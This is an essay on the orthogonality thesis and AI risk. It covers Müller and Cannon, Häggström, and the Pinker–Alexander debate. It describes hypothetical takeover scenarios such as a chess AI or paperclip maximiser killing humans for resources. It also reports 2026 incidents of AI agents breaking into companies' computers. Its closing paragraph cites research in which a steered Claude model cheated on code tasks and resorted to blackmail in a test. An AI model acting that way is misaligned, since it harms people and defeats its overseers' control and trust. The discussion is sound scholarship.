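Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and it would escape their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
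3. Superintelligent AI therefore threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the wide-ranging kind that people have, in the first and instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal, in the second. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term halfway through is invalid, so they look for a single meaning that makes both premises true.

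| Meaning of "intelligence" | AI would escape human control | Any intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |
| General | True | Doubtful |

Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is enough for an AI to escape. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens no one because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power, and eventually that it could secure its electricity supply by killing everyone. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine is already considering what is relevant outside the game, and they see no reason why it would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth going to such lengths.

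The other doubtful entry in the table concerns minds with general intelligence. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the changes. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see it as a waste of a life. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that a superintelligent machine could not reflect on its goals, would not bother to, would never revise them, or would revise them but fail to act on the revision. Müller and Cannon think all four claims conflict with what we know about people.

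Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. First, a defender could say that no goal is really better than any other, so a machine has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. But then human extinction is only a "risk" by some people's standards, and Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who warns about AI states or defends that assumption. Second, the machine might see that its goal is wrong but lack any motivation to change it. They doubt that such insight without motivation is possible. They still think that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say their own argument could be mistaken.

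### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answered within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that all intelligence is instrumental, because every kind of clever thinking can serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal and that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with. He thinks it would sometimes reflect on the goal but hardly ever revise it.

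A hypothetical paperclip maximiser might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard would still be the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would score very badly by that standard, so the machine would keep its original goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a case where a still more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in sight. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, the highest mountain in Sweden. The machine works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It can do this only because its old goal gives it a reason to.

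Müller and Cannon ask why a Go-playing superintelligence could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answers that it could think both, but that an intelligent machine also rejects false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, the machine will correctly conclude that the killing has zero utility rather than negative utility.

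He makes one large concession. His reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them has to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and doubts it, but not with certainty. It therefore lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if someone gives the combination a 30% chance of being true and would otherwise put the risk from AI at 10%, the new estimate is:

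(1 − 0.3) × 10% = 7%

Even that assumes that a moral machine would spare us. Häggström points out that Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on that morality might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

### Being able to revise a goal and having cause to

Müller and Cannon are right that a machine clever enough to escape human control would probably be able to think about its goals. But their examples suggest that such thinking usually relies on other goals. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is. The general may decide to lose a battle, but only to win the war. They also imagine an adult who lets a child win at chess.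 The adult does this because she cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning.

Müller and Cannon's argument also requires reflection to lead the machine away from dangerous goals reliably, because the ability to reflect would not by itself make people safe. Plenty of intelligent people have thought hard about their lives and remained cruel. If a superintelligent machine could do the same, it would still be dangerous, whichever kind of intelligence it had. Müller and Cannon have found a gap in the short version of the argument that AI is dangerous, but a defender can fill it by adding that reflection may leave a bad goal in place.

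Häggström's reply also has a weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for that reason, making paperclips could never have been its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This makes it true by definition that a machine won't abandon its final goal, much as Hume could attribute any act to a calm passion that nobody noticed. Häggström acknowledges that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

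His argument works best for a machine with a single, precise goal. People have many conflicting goals, and he suggests that confusion about what they want is partly why they revise them. His closest human example of a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Today's language models learned from human writing, so their aims, if they have any, are probably more like a person's mix of goals than a single quantity to maximise. That gives them more to draw on when reconsidering a goal, but a machine that can reason its way out of a bad goal might also abandon a good one.

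### A dilemma about human and machine reason

Someone who warns about AI may hold two beliefs that seem inconsistent. She thinks that she has overcome her own drives by reasoning, and she thinks that a machine could reason superbly without ever overcoming its goal. A critic can present this as a dilemma:

- If reason alone moves no one, a machine might well keep a terrible goal forever. But then reason can't by itself override human emotions and drives either.
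- If reason alone can move someone, people may be able to override their drives by reasoning. But then a very rational machine might see that its goal is worthless and correct it.

Most people who worry about AI can avoid inconsistency by accepting that reason alone moves no one and claiming only the control reading for themselves. A hunger striker who fasts out of love for his children needn't be able to reason his way out of loving them. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could have superb self-control, refusing every distraction for the sake of making paperclips, and never question that goal. Galef and Yudkowsky take roughly this view of people, so they can consistently apply the orthogonality thesis to machines.

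The belief reading doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis either, because the thesis allows a machine to get every fact right. Someone can consistently say both that she has set her fear aside to judge the danger from AI and that an AI could judge everything accurately and still not care about her.

People who accept the motive reading have more difficulty replying, but they can argue that being able to revise a goal is different from having a reason to. Bernard Williams's Owen Wingrave could think clearly about the army and still find no reason to enlist. A machine might likewise be open to argument but never meet an argument that gives it a reason to change its goals. A strict Kantian can't use this reply, though, because Kant thought that moral reasons apply to every rational being, whatever it cares about.

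The Kantian can use Bostrom's point that a motive can exist and still be outweighed. She can say that recognising a duty gives any rational being some motive to do it, but that a machine's makers may have given it a desire that is always stronger. This is consistent, but it commits her to accepting that a strong enough desire or emotion, such as ambition, love or terror, can also defeat reason in people.

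Or she can deny that a paperclip maximiser is rational in Kant's sense. On this view, it predicts and plans well but lacks whatever lets people recognise a duty. That may be right, but she would need to say what the missing capacity is, and why a machine that is better than people at nearly everything else wouldn't have it. Müller and Cannon press this question.

The dilemma therefore applies only to someone who makes the unusually strong claim that pure argument changed what she ultimately cares about and would do the same for any rational being, but that a superintelligent machine would be immune. A person comes close to this claim if she says she started to care about future generations purely because philosophy required it and also regards the orthogonality thesis as obvious. She could follow Häggström and treat the power of moral argument as uncertain, for herself as well as for the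 machine.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence and motive

Steven Pinker has long argued that people who fear AI mistake human drives for a part of intelligence. In a passage reposted by ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy "that intelligence implies a will to power", and says the two happened to occur together in *Homo sapiens*. He has also mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who discussed that remark in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* thought he had misunderstood the other side, and one wondered whether he had never read about the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

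Pinker's point is close to the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it presumably doesn't bring kindness either. But Pinker infers that a machine without a lust for power would have no reason to take over, whereas Bostrom thinks it might take over because power is useful for other goals, just as a person who doesn't love money may still need some to buy a house.

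In the ArtsJournal passage, Pinker also argues that a system that pursued paperclips while ignoring every other goal would be "artificially stupid". This is hard to reconcile with his statement, just before it, that intelligence has to be defined relative to goals, since a machine that turns people into paperclips is doing well at the goal of making paperclips. He is more convincing when he adds that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a machine and give it power. But that is a claim about engineers and governments, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, make it less reassuring than it was.

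In September 2026, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and said that they bring out the psychology of dominance. He apologised for any offence he had caused, but stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom, including the paperclip maximiser, are preposterous.

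Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because challenging Pinker to a duel would be illegal, and that it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage. He then answered Pinker's arguments "out of obligation". The letter is a small example of the control reading, since Alexander was angry, said so, and still replied to the arguments. Readers can't tell from this whether his anger affected how fairly he judged them.

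The first of the four arguments in Pinker's letter was about the nature of intelligence. He objected to treating intelligence as a single power that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited studies that found a general factor of ability in rats, primates and birds, meaning that animals that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. He said AI models show a similar pattern, since the ones that translate best are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

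He also reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would stop making silly mistakes, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Pinker wrote in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander wrote that by the autumn of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

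Alexander is plainly right about the progress. Pinker can still argue that even a brilliant machine has to run experiments to learn some things, which might slow it down. But neither point settles what a machine would want. If models keep improving at everything from sonnets to fluid dynamics, they will get better at achieving their goals, but according to the orthogonality thesis, their intelligence doesn't determine what those goals are.

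Pinker answered at length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He opened with a scene from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He noted that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The AI in the scene has been covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment", not out of a lust for domination. So the scenario doesn't rest on the fallacy that Pinker had complained about, though it does assume that the AI wants all those factories for some reason.

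Robbins (2026) describes more of the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical column written in Rand's voice. According to Robbins, Alexander argued that a machine can acquire goals that its builders didn't intend, and Pinker regarded its dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint about feelings dressed up as numbers, and it applies to an estimate of one in a million as much as to one in four.

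Robbins adds that Alexander mentioned a "pain vector" inside a model, and that Pinker called concern for machines' suffering "depraved". The picture of AI as an emotionless reasoner needs some correction. In 2026 Anthropic published research identifying patterns of internal activity in one of its Claude models that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. The patterns become active in situations where a person might feel those emotions. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on a programming task it couldn't solve honestly, and to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. This doesn't show that the model feels anything, and the patterns presumably come from learning to predict text written by people who do. But they influence the model's behavior, which is the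 part of emotion that matters most for safety. Sutskever wondered whether emotions do for people what a value function does for an AI, and this model seems to have learned something of the human version from text.
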